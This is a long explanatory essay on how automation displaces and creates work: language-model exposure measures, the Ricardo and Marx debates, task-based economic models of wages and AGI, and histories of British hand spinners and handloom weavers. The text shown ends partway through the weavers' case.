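# How automation removes some jobs and creates others, and why workers in exposed fields fear it

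## Tasks, jobs and the old fear of machines

Automation is the use of a machine or program to do a task that people did before. Power looms took over weaving in the nineteenth century, and accounting software took over much of bookkeeping in the twentieth. Both times, some workers lost their livelihoods, others found new kinds of work, and people argued over whether the gains made up for the losses. Office workers are now having that argument again over language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

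Economists who study automation usually begin with tasks. A task is a single piece of work, such as checking an invoice. A job is a set of tasks, and an occupation is a group of jobs with similar tasks. Machines take over tasks, and the effect on the job and the occupation depends a good deal on what other tasks the job includes.

### One clerk's bundle

In 1980 an American accounting clerk recorded transactions, reconciled bank statements, looked for discrepancies and compiled tables. Most of this work follows explicit rules, and employers gradually shifted much of it to software. The occupation survived, but David Autor and Neil Thompson found in *Expertise* (2025) that the number of bookkeepers and accounting clerks in the United States fell from 1.62 million in 1980 to 1.11 million in 2018, while their typical hourly pay, after inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17.

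The two MIT researchers argue that pay rose because the software removed filing and basic arithmetic, leaving harder work that fewer people could do. The work of stock and inventory clerks looked just as easy to automate in 1980, but scanners and inventory systems took over the difficult parts, such as tracking and pricing, and left counting and shelving. The number of these clerks grew from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Autor and Thompson concede that the accounting figures could also mean that computers let each clerk do so much work that employers needed fewer of them.

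Automating a task can change a job while employment in the occupation grows or shrinks. An occupation ends when machines take over all of its tasks, or when so few remain that employers add them to another job.

These figures are 38 years apart, and a clerk who was 40 in 1980 was 78 in 2018. Counts of an occupation cannot show whether the half-million missing posts were lost through retirement or dismissal, or whether the better pay went to newcomers rather than incumbents, the workers already in the occupation when the technology arrived.

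### What "exposure" measures

Researchers estimate jobs' exposure to a technology to guess where it might matter before employment figures change. Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that the technology could do, or that people already use it for. Research on language models mostly uses two measures of exposure.

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) estimates how exposed occupations are to language models. It uses O\*NET, a US government catalogue of some 19,000 tasks across about a thousand occupations. Human raters and the model GPT-4 both judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering its quality. A task scores 1 if the model alone could do that, ½ if somebody would first have to build extra software around the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's exposure, which the paper writes as β, is the average score of its tasks,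 with core tasks counting double.

Suppose a clerk has four tasks of equal weight, with ratings invented for this example. Writing to a supplier about a wrong invoice scores 1. Recording transactions and reconciling the bank statement score ½ each, because the model would need a connection to the ledger. Handling the petty cash scores 0. The clerk's β is the average of these scores, (1 + ½ + ½ + 0) / 4 = 0.5. On this scale, Eloundou and colleagues estimate that about 80% of American workers are in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% are in occupations with at least half exposed.

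The other measure counts what people actually do with AI. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) built it for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and named it observed exposure in *Labor market impacts of AI*. A task counts only if it appears often enough in work-related use of Claude and the 2023 ratings marked it as feasible. It gets full weight where Claude does the task by itself and half weight where a person works through it with Claude. A job's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time each takes. If our clerk's employer has automated the recording of transactions, the clerk drafts letters with Claude, and the four tasks take equal time, the score is (1 + ½ + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.375.

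The two measures can differ widely. For computer and mathematical occupations, Anthropic reports 94% on the 2023 ratings and 33% in observed use. Programmers have the highest observed score, at 75%, while about 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, score zero. The gap comes partly from the limits of the models and partly from law, missing software or the need for a person to check the result. The counting method also adds to it. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) point out in *Who Counts as Exposed* that a lawyer who uses a specialised legal service never appears in Claude's records. A task that the 2023 ratings marked as infeasible also scores zero, however often people now give it to Claude.

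Neither number forecasts job loss. The 2023 rating measures whether a person could finish a task in half the time, and Eloundou and colleagues say that it does not separate helping a worker from replacing one. Observed exposure comes a little closer because it gives automated use more weight, but it also measures only tasks. It does not cover what the employer does with the time saved, whether customers buy more when the price falls, or how hard the rest of the job is. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs* describes a talk in which Autor asked, "Is it the case that if you're exposed, you're hosed?" His counterexample was taxi driving, where employment rose 249% between 2000 and 2020 while wages stagnated, because the technology let more people do the job.

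Exposure figures also depend heavily on choices that have little to do with any worker. One is the weight of ½ for tasks that need extra software, which is a convention. When Mouchel and colleagues set it to 0, the GPT-4 ratings put 5.5 million Americans in occupations with exposure above one half; at ½ the figure is 36.2 million, and at 1 it is 74.1 million. Another is the choice of rater. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) cites a replication by Yin and colleagues in which three newer models applied the 2023 rules and their average ratings differed by a factor of 3.6. Such variable scores are a poor basis for telling any one clerk what will happen. They are more useful for sorting occupations into groups, so that researchers can check whether employment, pay or worry differ between them.

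### Two centuries of the same dispute

In the 1810s, when English textile workers were breaking machines, the economist David Ricardo thought machinery was good for everyone, apart from some inconvenience while people changed trades. His example was stockings. If machines let the same workers make four times as many stockings and customers want only twice as many, the trade must discharge some of its workers. But the owner of the capital that paid them still has it and wants a return on it, so he will hire them to make something else.

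In 1821 Ricardo took this back in a new chapter of the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. He imagined a capitalist with £7,000 in buildings and tools who spends £13,000 a year on wages. The workers produce goods worth £15,000, which covers the wages and leaves £2,000 profit. One year the capitalist sets half of them to building a machine. He ends the year with a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500, so he is as rich as before. He takes his usual £2,000 from the goods, which leaves £5,500 for next year's wages. More than half of the labour he used to employ is then redundant, and since his profit need not suffer, he has no reason to avoid building the machine. Ricardo concluded that the workers' belief that machines often hurt them was "not founded on prejudice and error".

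He qualified this more than people who quote him tend to mention. The example assumes a sudden switch to machines, but owners mostly introduce them gradually and pay for them with new savings. Cheaper goods also let owners save more, and they use those savings to hire people again. He opposed discouraging machinery because the capital would then go abroad and employ nobody at home.

Many economists kept to the more comfortable view that a machine which displaces workers necessarily frees enough capital to employ the same workers again. Karl Marx (1867) attributes this view to James Mill, John Stuart Mill and several others in *The Theory of Compensation as Regards the Workpeople Displaced by Machinery*, a section of *Capital*. He replies with the example of a carpet factory whose owner dismisses 50 of 100 workers, each earning £30 a year, and spends the £1,500 saved in wages on machinery.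 None of that money is then free to hire anybody. Had the machinery cost only £1,000, the remaining £500 would rehire about 16 of the 50.

The sum covers only the year of purchase. A machine that lasts ten years saves the owner nine more years of wages, and that money goes into lower prices, profit or new investment, any of which may create a job somewhere. Marx accepted much of this. He wrote that machinery may raise employment in other industries, and pointed to coal mining and the new trade of machine-building. He looked for the new jobs in the 1861 census of England and Wales and found 94,145 people employed in gas, telegraphy, photography, steam navigation and railways, out of roughly eight million he counted as working.

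He denied that any of this compensated the carpet-makers. They knew one narrow trade and were worth little outside it. The better openings elsewhere went to the new recruits who enter the labour market every year, while most of the dismissed, he claimed, starved. He asserts this without giving figures for their fate. It is still the most durable part of his case, because its truth does not depend on what happens to the total number of jobs.

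In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), published during the slump, John Maynard Keynes supplied the modern name, "technological unemployment", for unemployment that arises because people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He thought it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment" on the way to a world four to eight times richer within a century. But such a phase can outlast most people's working lives. Autor and Thompson (2026) note in *Beyond Job Displacement* that in the Industrial Revolution, five decades passed before working-class living standards began to rise.

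The standard reply to such fears is that they rest on the lump-of-labour fallacy, the belief that the amount of work is fixed, so any work a machine does is lost to people. The name goes back to the economist David Schloss, who in the early 1890s described a workman who felt guilty about using a machine to make washers, the metal discs that sit under a screw, as though he were taking work from his mates. In a retelling carried by the blog Angry Bear, the economist Daniel Susskind explains that faster production makes washers cheaper, so customers buy more, and there may be more work for the workman's mates.

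This argument answers the claim that automation must reduce employment, but it does not show, as people often suppose, that automation cannot reduce employment or cannot hurt anyone for long. Susskind accepts that the amount of work grows but denies that people must get the extra work. In the example that HRM Online quotes, satellite navigation makes human drivers better today and will make driverless cars better later. In *A World Without Work*, Susskind (2026) separates two kinds of technological unemployment. In the frictional kind, there are enough jobs, but the people without work have the wrong skills, live in the wrong place or cannot see themselves in the work on offer. In the structural kind, there is not enough work for people to do. He thinks past generations were wrong to expect the structural kind but that the next ones may be right. Autor and Thompson also reject the idea that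 the amount of work is fixed, yet they find, much as Marx complained, that new expertise usually benefits different workers from those whose expertise has lost its value.

### Four questions in one saying

"Automation destroys some jobs and creates others" is true, and it runs together several claims that need different evidence:

1. Do whole occupations disappear?
2. Does enough new work appear to replace what was lost?
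3. Do the people who lost the old work get the new work?
4. Does the fear of losing work fall on the people whose tasks are exposed?

Census and labour-force counts can show that an occupation is shrinking or has vanished, but they do not show why, since changes in fashion, imports and recessions also destroy jobs. Finding the cause requires case histories in which the date and place of a machine's introduction are known.

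Judging whether there is enough new work requires comparing the number of jobs that did not exist at an earlier date with the number lost since then. Marx made a rough attempt to count the new jobs using the 1861 census. A list of new job titles is not enough, because one title may cover forty people or four million. Researchers can estimate the net effect by comparing places that adopted a machine heavily with places that did not.

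Job totals don't show whether the people who lost old jobs got the new ones. That takes records that follow individuals for years, such as linked censuses, tax files or payrolls. The unemployment rate can also miss a good deal. The main US household survey records unemployed people's last job, but Anthropic points out that many young people looking for a first job have no occupation on record, and some stop looking. An employer that stops hiring juniors can therefore shut them out of an occupation without raising that occupation's unemployment figures.

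To measure workers' fear of automation, researchers have to survey them and compare their answers with how exposed their own tasks are. The wording of the questions matters because a person can expect machines to reduce employment across the economy yet feel safe in their own job, or the reverse. Researchers can also ask workers to rate their own exposure. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 Report* (2026) surveyed about 9,700 Claude users, asking what share of their tasks AI could already do entirely on its own. Roughly 30% of them worked in computer and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of American workers, so their answers do not represent the workforce as a whole. To test whether facts about employment reduce worry, researchers can run experiments that show the facts to some respondents but not others, then ask both groups how worried they are.

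## The theory of how machines take tasks and where new jobs come from

Ricardo and Marx each reasoned from one imaginary employer who buys a machine. Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) models a whole economy, and much later theory builds on its model. The model reduces the old dispute to a few quantities, so readers can see what must be true for workers to gain or lose.

### Tasks on a line

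Making a shirt takes many tasks, including designing it, spinning the yarn, weaving and dyeing the cloth, keeping the accounts and getting the shirt to a shop. Acemoglu and Restrepo place all such tasks on a line, from those people do worst compared with machines to those they do best. The line runs from N − 1 to N, so its length is always 1. Automation has reached a point I on the line, so machines do the tasks below I and people do the rest.

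Inventions can move either point. A machine that can do one more task moves I up. A new task that people do better than machines moves N up. Acemoglu and Restrepo give the example of new market research methods in textiles. Because the line keeps its length, each new task at the top removes an old one from the bottom. They fix the length for convenience and note that nothing major changes if the old tasks stay. They also assume that using a machine is cheaper wherever one exists, and that firms take up new tasks immediately.

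In the simplest version, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case, each task gets the same share of total spending, however cheap it becomes. Labour's share of income is then the length of the line that people cover, N − I. If N is 1 and I is 0.40, workers receive 60% of income and the owners of machines receive 40%. The formula is more complicated in other cases, but automation still lowers labour's share and new tasks raise it. Estimates for real industries are fairly close to the simple case.

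If machines take over another twentieth of the tasks, I rises to 0.45 and labour's share falls from 0.60 to 0.55. This fall is the displacement effect. Total wages equal output multiplied by labour's share, so they would fall by 8.3% if output did not change.

But firms bought the machines to save money. Cheaper production raises output and spending, and some of the extra spending goes to tasks that people still do. This is the productivity effect. To keep total wages level, output must rise by a factor of 0.60 / 0.55, or about 9.1%. An economy growing at 2% a year would take more than four years to grow that much.

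If output rises by only 4%, total wages are about 4.7% lower than before automation. If people then invent new tasks worth 0.05 of the line, N rises to 1.05 and labour's share returns to 0.60, which is the reinstatement effect. Total wages end up 4% above where they started, plus whatever the new tasks add to output. In this model, new tasks always raise the demand for labour, while automation may raise or lower it.

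The model gives total wages, not the number of jobs. A 5% fall could mean that one worker in twenty loses their job while everyone else's pay stays the same, or that everyone keeps their job and earns 5% less. Which happens depends on how readily people will work for less and how the labour market is organised, and Acemoglu and Restrepo leave both out.

### A machine barely better than the worker

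Automation raises output only because it saves money. If a machine costs nearly as much as the workers it replaces, the displacement effect is just as large, but the productivity effect is close to zero. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore worry less about brilliant machines than about what they call "so-so technologies". One of their examples is automated customer service, which replaced human agents. People generally consider it poor, so it probably saved little once quality is counted.

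The Cobb-Douglas case also shows how large the saving has to be. Suppose again that machines take over a twentieth of all tasks, while the amounts of labour and capital stay fixed. If the machines cost half as much as the workers for those tasks, output is multiplied by about 2^0.05, a rise of 3.5%. If they cost a tenth as much, it is multiplied by 10^0.05, a rise of 12.2%. Total wages are the new output multiplied by the new labour share of 0.55.

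| Machines' cost for the tasks, relative to workers' cost | Rise in output | Change in total wages |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | −7.8% |
| 50% | 3.5% | −5.1% |
| 17.5% | 9.1% | 0 |
| 10% | 12.2% | +2.9% |

On these assumptions, machines must cut the cost of the tasks by more than four-fifths before workers as a group gain. The threshold is this high partly because the assumptions hold the amount of capital fixed. In practice, automation makes capital more profitable, so people invest more, and the extra machines raise the value of the work that only people can do. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) examines the opposite extreme, in which investment responds at once and keeps the return on capital constant. Every step of automation then raises wages, until machines can do everything. Real economies are somewhere in between, depending largely on how fast investment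 responds.

The saving also depends on what workers earn. A machine saves more when it replaces scarce, highly paid workers than when it replaces low-paid ones, and is then more likely to raise the demand for labour. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that this might explain why automation seems to have gone better for workers in Germany, Japan and South Korea, where ageing has made production workers scarce, than for those in the United States.

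Improving a machine that is already in use doesn't necessarily displace workers. When a factory replaces an old power loom with a faster one, no weaver loses a task, because a machine was already doing it. Output rises and labour's share of income hardly changes, so demand for labour increases. So the first machine to do a task can hurt workers while later improvements to it help them.

Automation in one industry can also shift spending to others, which helps labour if the growing industries use more of it. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's example, labour's share of American farm income fell from 33% to 17% between about 1850 and 1870 as horse-drawn reapers and harvesters spread. Overall demand for labour still increased. Manufacturing was growing at the time and paid workers a larger share of its income, and that share rose from 47% in 1850 to 55% by 1890.

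### When a single occupation grows

A weaver or bookkeeper has more reason to care about their own occupation than about total wages. The outcome for that occupation depends mostly on how much more customers buy when the price falls.

If a product's only cost is labour, a free machine that halves the labour needed for each unit also halves the cost of each unit. If competition makes firms pass on the saving, the price halves too. Employment is labour per unit multiplied by units sold, so it stays level only if sales double.

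The effect on employment depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one per cent. If this elasticity, ε, is constant, halving the price multiplies sales by 2^ε. If each unit also takes half as much labour, employment changes by a factor of 2^ε / 2, or 2^(ε − 1), so it grows when ε is above one and shrinks when ε is below one. With an elasticity of 1.5, sales rise to 2.83 times their old level and employment grows by about 41%. With an elasticity of 0.5, sales rise by only 41% and employment falls by about 29%.

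In Ricardo's stocking example, output per worker quadrupled but sales only doubled, so half the workers lost their jobs. If the price fell in proportion to the labour needed, the elasticity of demand was 0.5, below the 1 needed to keep employment from falling.

Their customers did have money left over. At an elasticity of 0.5, halving the price cuts total spending on the product by 29%, and people can spend the difference on something else. This is how a shrinking trade can lead to jobs in other trades, though the formula does not determine who gets them.

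Most products have other costs besides labour, which makes it harder for employment to grow. If wages are a share s of the cost, a 1% fall in labour per unit lowers the total cost and the price by only s per cent. Sales then rise by s × ε per cent, where ε is the price elasticity of demand. Employment therefore changes by about (s × ε − 1) per cent, and it grows only if s × ε is greater than one. With wages at 60% of cost and an elasticity of 1.5, s × ε is 0.9, and the occupation shrinks slightly. If labour were the only cost, s × ε would be 1.5, and the occupation would grow.

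Repeated automation also lowers s. Employment grows only if the elasticity is above 1.7 when wages are 60% of the cost, and above 3.3 when they are 30%. An occupation can therefore grow through the early stages of automation and shrink later, even if customers' behaviour never changes. Their behaviour probably does change, since people who already own plenty of shirts will not buy many more when the price falls again. Researchers usually look for this pattern in cotton weaving and bank telling.

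Support staff are especially vulnerable under this formula. If bookkeepers' wages are 2% of a furniture maker's costs and the elasticity of demand for furniture is 2, then s × ε is 0.04. Software that halves the bookkeeping work will hardly change the price of a table, so furniture sales will not rise enough to save the bookkeepers' jobs. Those jobs depend on whether the firm wants more bookkeeping once it is cheap, such as monthly accounts instead of yearly ones.

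This reasoning holds only for small changes. The examples also assume that the machine costs nothing and that pay, customers' incomes and the prices of rival products stay the same. In practice, the cost of a real machine offsets part of the saving. A firm without competitors can also keep the saving as profit, in which case the price need not fall much and there is little reason for sales to rise.

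### Which tasks the machine takes

None of these calculations distinguishes between automating the hard part of a job and automating the easy part. Autor and Thompson use this difference to explain why accounting clerks' numbers fell while their pay rose, and why the opposite happened to inventory clerks. The model in *Expertise* rests on two assumptions. The first is that people who can do a hard task can also do an easier one, but not the reverse. The second is that employers cannot easily split up the tasks in a job, so a worker must be able to do every task that machines have not taken over. Business travellers, for example, file their own expense claims because only they know what each receipt was for.

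The hardest remaining task therefore determines who can do the job. When machines take the easy tasks, workers spend more of their time on the hard ones, produce more and earn more. Few other people can do the hard tasks, so employment in the occupation falls relative to occupations that have become easier to enter. If machines take the hard tasks instead, nearly anyone can do what is left, so newcomers arrive and pay falls.

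The same occupation can first gain from automation and then lose from it. In the model, machines take over easier tasks before harder ones, and pay in a skilled occupation rises as long as one of its hard tasks still needs a person. When machines take over the last hard task, pay drops immediately to the level of unskilled work. The number of people in the occupation jumps, then slowly declines as automation continues elsewhere. Someone with twenty years of experience could therefore benefit from automation for most of a career, then lose the entire skill premium at once. Each step of automation in the model raises total output but leaves some workers worse off.

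Testing this requires a measure of how much expertise a task takes. Autor and Thompson use the words in official job descriptions. They treat rare words that mostly turn up in one field, such as "conduit", as signs of expert work, and common words as signs of work that most people could do. They compared the tasks listed for 303 American occupations in 1977 and 2018, using a language model to match tasks whose wording had changed. For file clerks, the 2018 list no longer included operating a keypunch, but it added entering data into computer systems.

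The results mostly fit the theory. When an occupation's required expertise rose by a tenth of a standard deviation in a decade, its pay grew by about 1.8% more than otherwise and its employment by about 5% less. Separately, occupations whose number of tasks grew by 10% had about 3% more pay growth and 14% more employment growth. So losing tasks tends to shrink an occupation, as in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, but the effect also depends on which tasks it loses.

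These are weak correlations. Changes in expertise explain only about 4% of the differences in pay growth left after accounting for the other factors. To get closer to a cause, Autor and Thompson used the fact that computers mainly replaced routine tasks, those that follow explicit rules. Routine tasks made up about 66% of the tasks that disappeared and 17% of those that were added. They calculated how each occupation's expertise would have changed if it had lost all the routine tasks it had in 1977, and found that this predicted later changes in pay well. Relative to other occupations, pay fell where the routine tasks had been the expert ones and rose where they had been the easy ones.

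Across the full sample, the predicted change in expertise had almost no relation to employment. A strong relation appeared only when Autor and Thompson dropped four occupations that had collapsed: telephone operators, office machine operators, textile machine operators and lathe operators. Typists, mail carriers and bank tellers were never in the sample, because the classification counted all their tasks as routine and left nothing to measure. There are fair technical reasons for both exclusions, and Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the four collapses run counter to their model, which assumes that every job keeps some work that machines cannot do. But the excluded occupations may well be the ones that workers who fear automation have in mind. The theory is a good guide to what happens when a job loses some of its tasks, but a much weaker one when it loses nearly all of them.

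Autor and Thompson also could not reliably separate changes in the same workers' pay from changes in who held the jobs. When an occupation comes to require more expertise and pays more, some of its earlier workers may have left because they couldn't do the harder work.

### Why anyone invents new tasks

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, the creation of new tasks (N) does not have to keep pace with automation (I). Someone has to find new uses for people's labor, and needs a reason to look for them. People who are relaxed about automation often say that new tasks have always arrived, and there are many examples. Acemoglu and Restrepo list the machinists, repairmen, conductors, managers and financiers of the nineteenth century, and the programming, database and computer security work that came with computers.

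High wages make it profitable to replace people with machines. If automation then pushes wages down, the next replacement saves less, and a new product or service that uses cheap labour becomes more attractive. Automation can therefore weaken the motive for more automation. This is probably the best theoretical argument for expecting new tasks, but it is not very comforting, because the correction starts only after wages have fallen. Acemoglu and Restrepo add that new tasks take longer to pay off than automation does.

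Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that since 1987 new tasks have appeared more slowly in the United States, while automation has displaced workers faster. They suggest several possible reasons. The tax code subsidises equipment and taxes employment, so a firm may automate a task even when the machine is no better than the worker. Large technology companies, which have built their businesses on automation and small workforces, now steer much of the innovation. Government support for long-term research has declined. A new task may also fail to spread because too few people have the skills for it. Acemoglu and Restrepo do not test these explanations and say that they lack complete answers.

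New work also appears when people want to buy something new. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, trace new kinds of work to sudden increases in demand at particular times and places. The Second World War was one source of such demand, and building war plants seems to have helped local workers move into better-paid work that required more expertise, according to a summary in the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*. If so, governments can create new work through what they buy and build, without waiting for wages to fall.

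Autor and colleagues also find that new work pays a premium because it requires knowledge that few people have yet. Most workers in existing jobs lack that knowledge, so this helps them less than it helps labour as a whole.

The claim that new tasks will always arrive assumes that demand, prices and policy will keep rewarding people who invent them. Two centuries of experience give that assumption some support, and it would be odd if the process stopped for no reason. But a new task protects workers only if they do it better than machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo mention in a footnote that some new tasks, such as automated detection, suit machines from the start, but they don't consider these tasks further. Researchers have since built models in which all new tasks are like that.

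### If machines can do the new tasks too

Korinek and Suh study the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform all tasks that humans can. They break work into much smaller pieces than a job description does. Teaching economics, for instance, includes recalling a theory, preparing slides, noticing puzzled faces and marking problem sets. They treat these pieces as unchanging and argue that an invention only combines them in new ways.

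Their example of a task that AI seems to have created is prompt engineering, or writing instructions for a language model. It combines things people could do long before language models existed: deciding what they want, writing a request, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. If machines can do each of these, they can do the new task as soon as someone invents it. N may then keep rising without adding anything that only people can do.

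Korinek and Suh rank pieces of work by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the amount of computing a machine needs to do them. Wages can rise forever if complexity has no upper limit and enough very complex work remains. If there is a limit, machines eventually reach it, no work is left that only people can do, and wages collapse. They see the human brain's finite capacity as a reason to expect a limit. A society might still choose to keep some tasks for people, such as the work of priests and judges.

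Wages can fall well before that date. As machines take over more tasks, workers crowd into the remaining ones, while the available capital spreads over more tasks. Labour is scarcer than capital, and earns more, as long as each human task has less labour than each automated task has capital. If K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour, each measured by how much work it can do, labour loses this advantage once the automated share of tasks reaches K / (K + L). That share is one half when K and L are equal, and 10/11, or about 91%, when there is ten times as much capital as labour.

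In an example with ten times as much capital, and tasks that are very hard to substitute for one another, wages rise until machines do about 80% of the tasks. From about 83% they plunge, losing some 85% of their value by the time machines do 91%. The exact percentages depend on the numbers Korinek and Suh chose, but the shape of the curve is harder to dismiss. While wages were still rising, the economy would have a long record of automation raising them, and nobody could predict the fall from that record alone. This is a problem for predictions that workers will be fine if they rely only on past experience.

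Korinek and Suh use their model to simulate four possible futures, not to make a forecast. In the one closest to past experience, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, so some tasks always remain, and wages grow about as fast as in the last century. In two others, machines can do every task after 20 years in one and 5 in the other, and wages collapse as that point approaches. These dates are assumptions taken from a 2023 guess by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. In the fourth, AI quickly automates a large block of work but leaves a long tail of harder tasks, and wages collapse, then recover once enough new capital has built up.

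Korinek and Suh also give reasons why the collapse might not happen. If enough people insist on human priests, judges and the like, these "nostalgic jobs" can keep labour scarce and wages growing, even when machines could do everything. Slower automation can also leave workers much better off, though the economy gives up a growing part of its output. Where workers differ in skill, a shrinking group of stars may earn more and more while most people's labour loses its value, a split that an average wage would hide.

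### Bottlenecks and the price of computing

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) asks what happens to wages in the long run if AGI arrives and computing power keeps growing without limit. He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is essential to growth, and may include producing energy, feeding people, logistics and science. Supplementary work is valuable, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. Restrepo suggests that this second kind includes the arts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics.

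In this model, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. This contradicts a popular reply to fears about AI, that people will always keep the tasks at which they are least bad compared with machines, just as a poor country can still trade with a rich one. Restrepo argues that if only people did one kind of bottleneck work, such as logistics, growing computing power would keep expanding the rest of the economy while the number of dispatchers stayed fixed. The shortage of dispatchers would make logistics so expensive that it would soon be worth using computers there too. Only supplementary work can remain purely human, because other work does not depend on it.

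People can still earn a living in this world. Computing power has other uses, so using it to replace a person always costs something, and that cost sets a ceiling on the person's pay. If it takes $40 of computing to do what a translator does in an hour, no employer will pay a translator more than $40 an hour. The ceiling also applies to work that only people do, because employers keep people in those jobs only while their pay is lower than the cost of the computing that could replace them.

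As the economy grows, labour's share of income approaches zero, even if no wage falls. Suppose total wages are 60 in an economy that produces 100. If wages stay at 60 while growing computing power raises output to 1,000, labour's share drops from 60% to 6%. Most of the other 94% goes to the owners of computers. Restrepo discusses sharing it through a universal income or by treating computing power as a public resource, like land.

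Fortune (2026) described the paper as an argument that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough. Restrepo is more cautious, calling this an "intriguing possibility" that depends on how much of today's work is supplementary. If all work is bottleneck work, machines will eventually be used in all of it.

Restrepo also argues that AGI cannot make workers as a group poorer. If it did, some of them could set up a zone without AGI, work as they did before and earn what they used to. Korinek and Suh, by contrast, find that wages collapse. The results differ largely because they have different starting points. The economy before AGI in Restrepo's proof has no computing power. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage after full automation equals the wage in an economy with no automation. In both models, then, wages fall no lower than they would be in a world without the machines.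 Workers today already benefit from machines that make their remaining tasks more valuable, so their pay could fall a long way before it reached that level.

Restrepo acknowledges another weakness in the zone argument, which is that people in the zone would have to outbid the AGI economy for land, energy and materials. Restrepo thinks the danger is limited because AGI would also help expand the supply of these resources. Korinek and Suh are more pessimistic. In their model, a fixed supply of minerals or other matter can halt growth and make the fall in wages worse.

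The same long-run theory allows for a gentle or a brutal transition for workers, depending on what limits automation. If the limit is computing power, Restrepo finds that total wages rise throughout. Workers in a given trade have spells of falling pay as machines take some of their tasks, and they move gradually to the tasks that remain. If computing power is plentiful and the limit is knowing how to automate a task, each breakthrough takes effect at once. Employment in the task drops suddenly, and once the last task in a trade is automated, pay in that trade drops too. Meanwhile, people whose tasks have not yet been automated may earn large premiums.

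In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) welcome the decision to define AGI in economic terms because it makes rigorous argument possible. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether the definition describes anything real. Restrepo assumes that enough computing power can make up for any lack of a human touch, and gives the example of an AI therapist that is always available and never tires. That seems plausible where people care about the result, but less so where they care who does the work, as with a judge or a live performer. In those cases, even unlimited computing power might not be enough. Korinek and Suh's nostalgic jobs depend on this preference for human workers. Neither model can be used to estimate how many people would pay for human work, or how many jobs that would support.

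## Case histories of weavers, telephone operators and bank tellers

Economic theory allows almost any outcome for a trade when machines take over its tasks, so economists look to past cases. They most often cite textile workers, telephone operators and bank tellers. The records are good enough to trace the number of jobs in each trade, but researchers can use them to follow individual workers only in the case of the operators.

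### Hand spinners

Spinning turns loose wool, cotton or flax into yarn. Before the factories, women and some children did it at home on a wheel, and the economic historian Burnette notes that one weaver could need yarn from up to ten spinners. Schneider, in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, estimates that about 700,000 people, or 8% of the British population, did this work around 1770. It was probably the largest source of employment outside farming. It also suited women who did seasonal farm work, since they could spin when there was no work on the farms.

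Spinning paid badly. In 1788 Thomas Pownall, a former colonial governor, calculated that a spinner walked 33 miles back and forth at her wheel to earn 2s. 8d. An older history, *The Industrial Revolution*, records that rates in the Eastern Counties fell from 7d. or 8d. a day to 4d. over forty years, though the trade was also moving away from that region.

The economic historian Robert Allen has argued that Britain industrialised first because its labour was expensive, which made labour-saving machines worth inventing. Humphries and Schneider (2019), in *Spinning the industrial revolution*, reconstructed spinners' earnings and found no high-wage economy in their trade. In a later wage series, they also found no trend in spinners' pay that would have encouraged inventors to replace them. Low wages therefore seem to have given the spinners little protection. Output per worker rose more than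 a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830, a saving large enough that a machine could pay for itself even where labour was very cheap.

Machines took over cotton spinning first, then wool and flax, and by the 1830s factories did all the spinning. Nobody collected unemployment statistics then, so Schneider used more than 200 written sources on what work women could get. Around 1770 the travel writer Arthur Young found work for women widely available in England, and spinning in more than half of the places he described. Of the 1,563 parishes that replied to a royal commission on poor relief in 1834, 34% reported little or irregular work for women and 14% reported none. Schneider also compared the places that appear in both sources. More than 40% of them had spinning in Young's day. In 1834 none reported it, and half had little or irregular work for women.

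The new factories employed less than 1% of the population in 1851, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. Schneider concludes that about 7.5% of the population would have needed other work, and that many never found enough of it.

The parish replies cannot prove how much of this the machines caused. The farming slump after the Napoleonic Wars would also have left women without work, and officials answering questions about poor relief had reasons to emphasize poverty. But officials in several parishes blamed the loss of spinning without being asked about it, and the change is too large and widespread for the machines to have played only a small part.

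A woman who was 25 in 1770 would have been 89 in 1834, so the parishes were mostly describing the spinners' daughters and granddaughters, who had never lost a spinning job because there were none left to take. In this case, later entrants suffered along with the workers who lost their jobs. Schneider suggests that the loss of spinning helped to push women out of paid work, and notes that their employment in Britain did not return to its pre-industrial level until the 1980s.

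### Handloom weavers

Spinning machines were at first very good for weavers. They let factories make cheap yarn, which people had to weave by hand until power looms improved. Allen's *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom* describes how demand for handloom weavers soared after the 1780s and their earnings rose, in what historians call the weavers' golden age. Those earnings also made it more worthwhile to develop a weaving machine. High wages probably did not bring about the spinning machine, but they may well have hastened the power loom.

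Handloom weavers' real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820, according to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024). Yet by the estimates historians usually quote, the number of handloom weavers in British cotton grew over those years to about 240,000, and the country had only some 14,000 power looms in 1820. Job numbers alone would have made the trade look healthy. Crowding and wartime disruptions to trade probably explain a good part of the early fall in pay. Plain cotton weaving was easy to learn, so newcomers kept arriving. Power looms later replaced most of the weavers. Factories had about 100,000 power looms by 1833, and by 1850 only about 40,000 handloom weavers remained.

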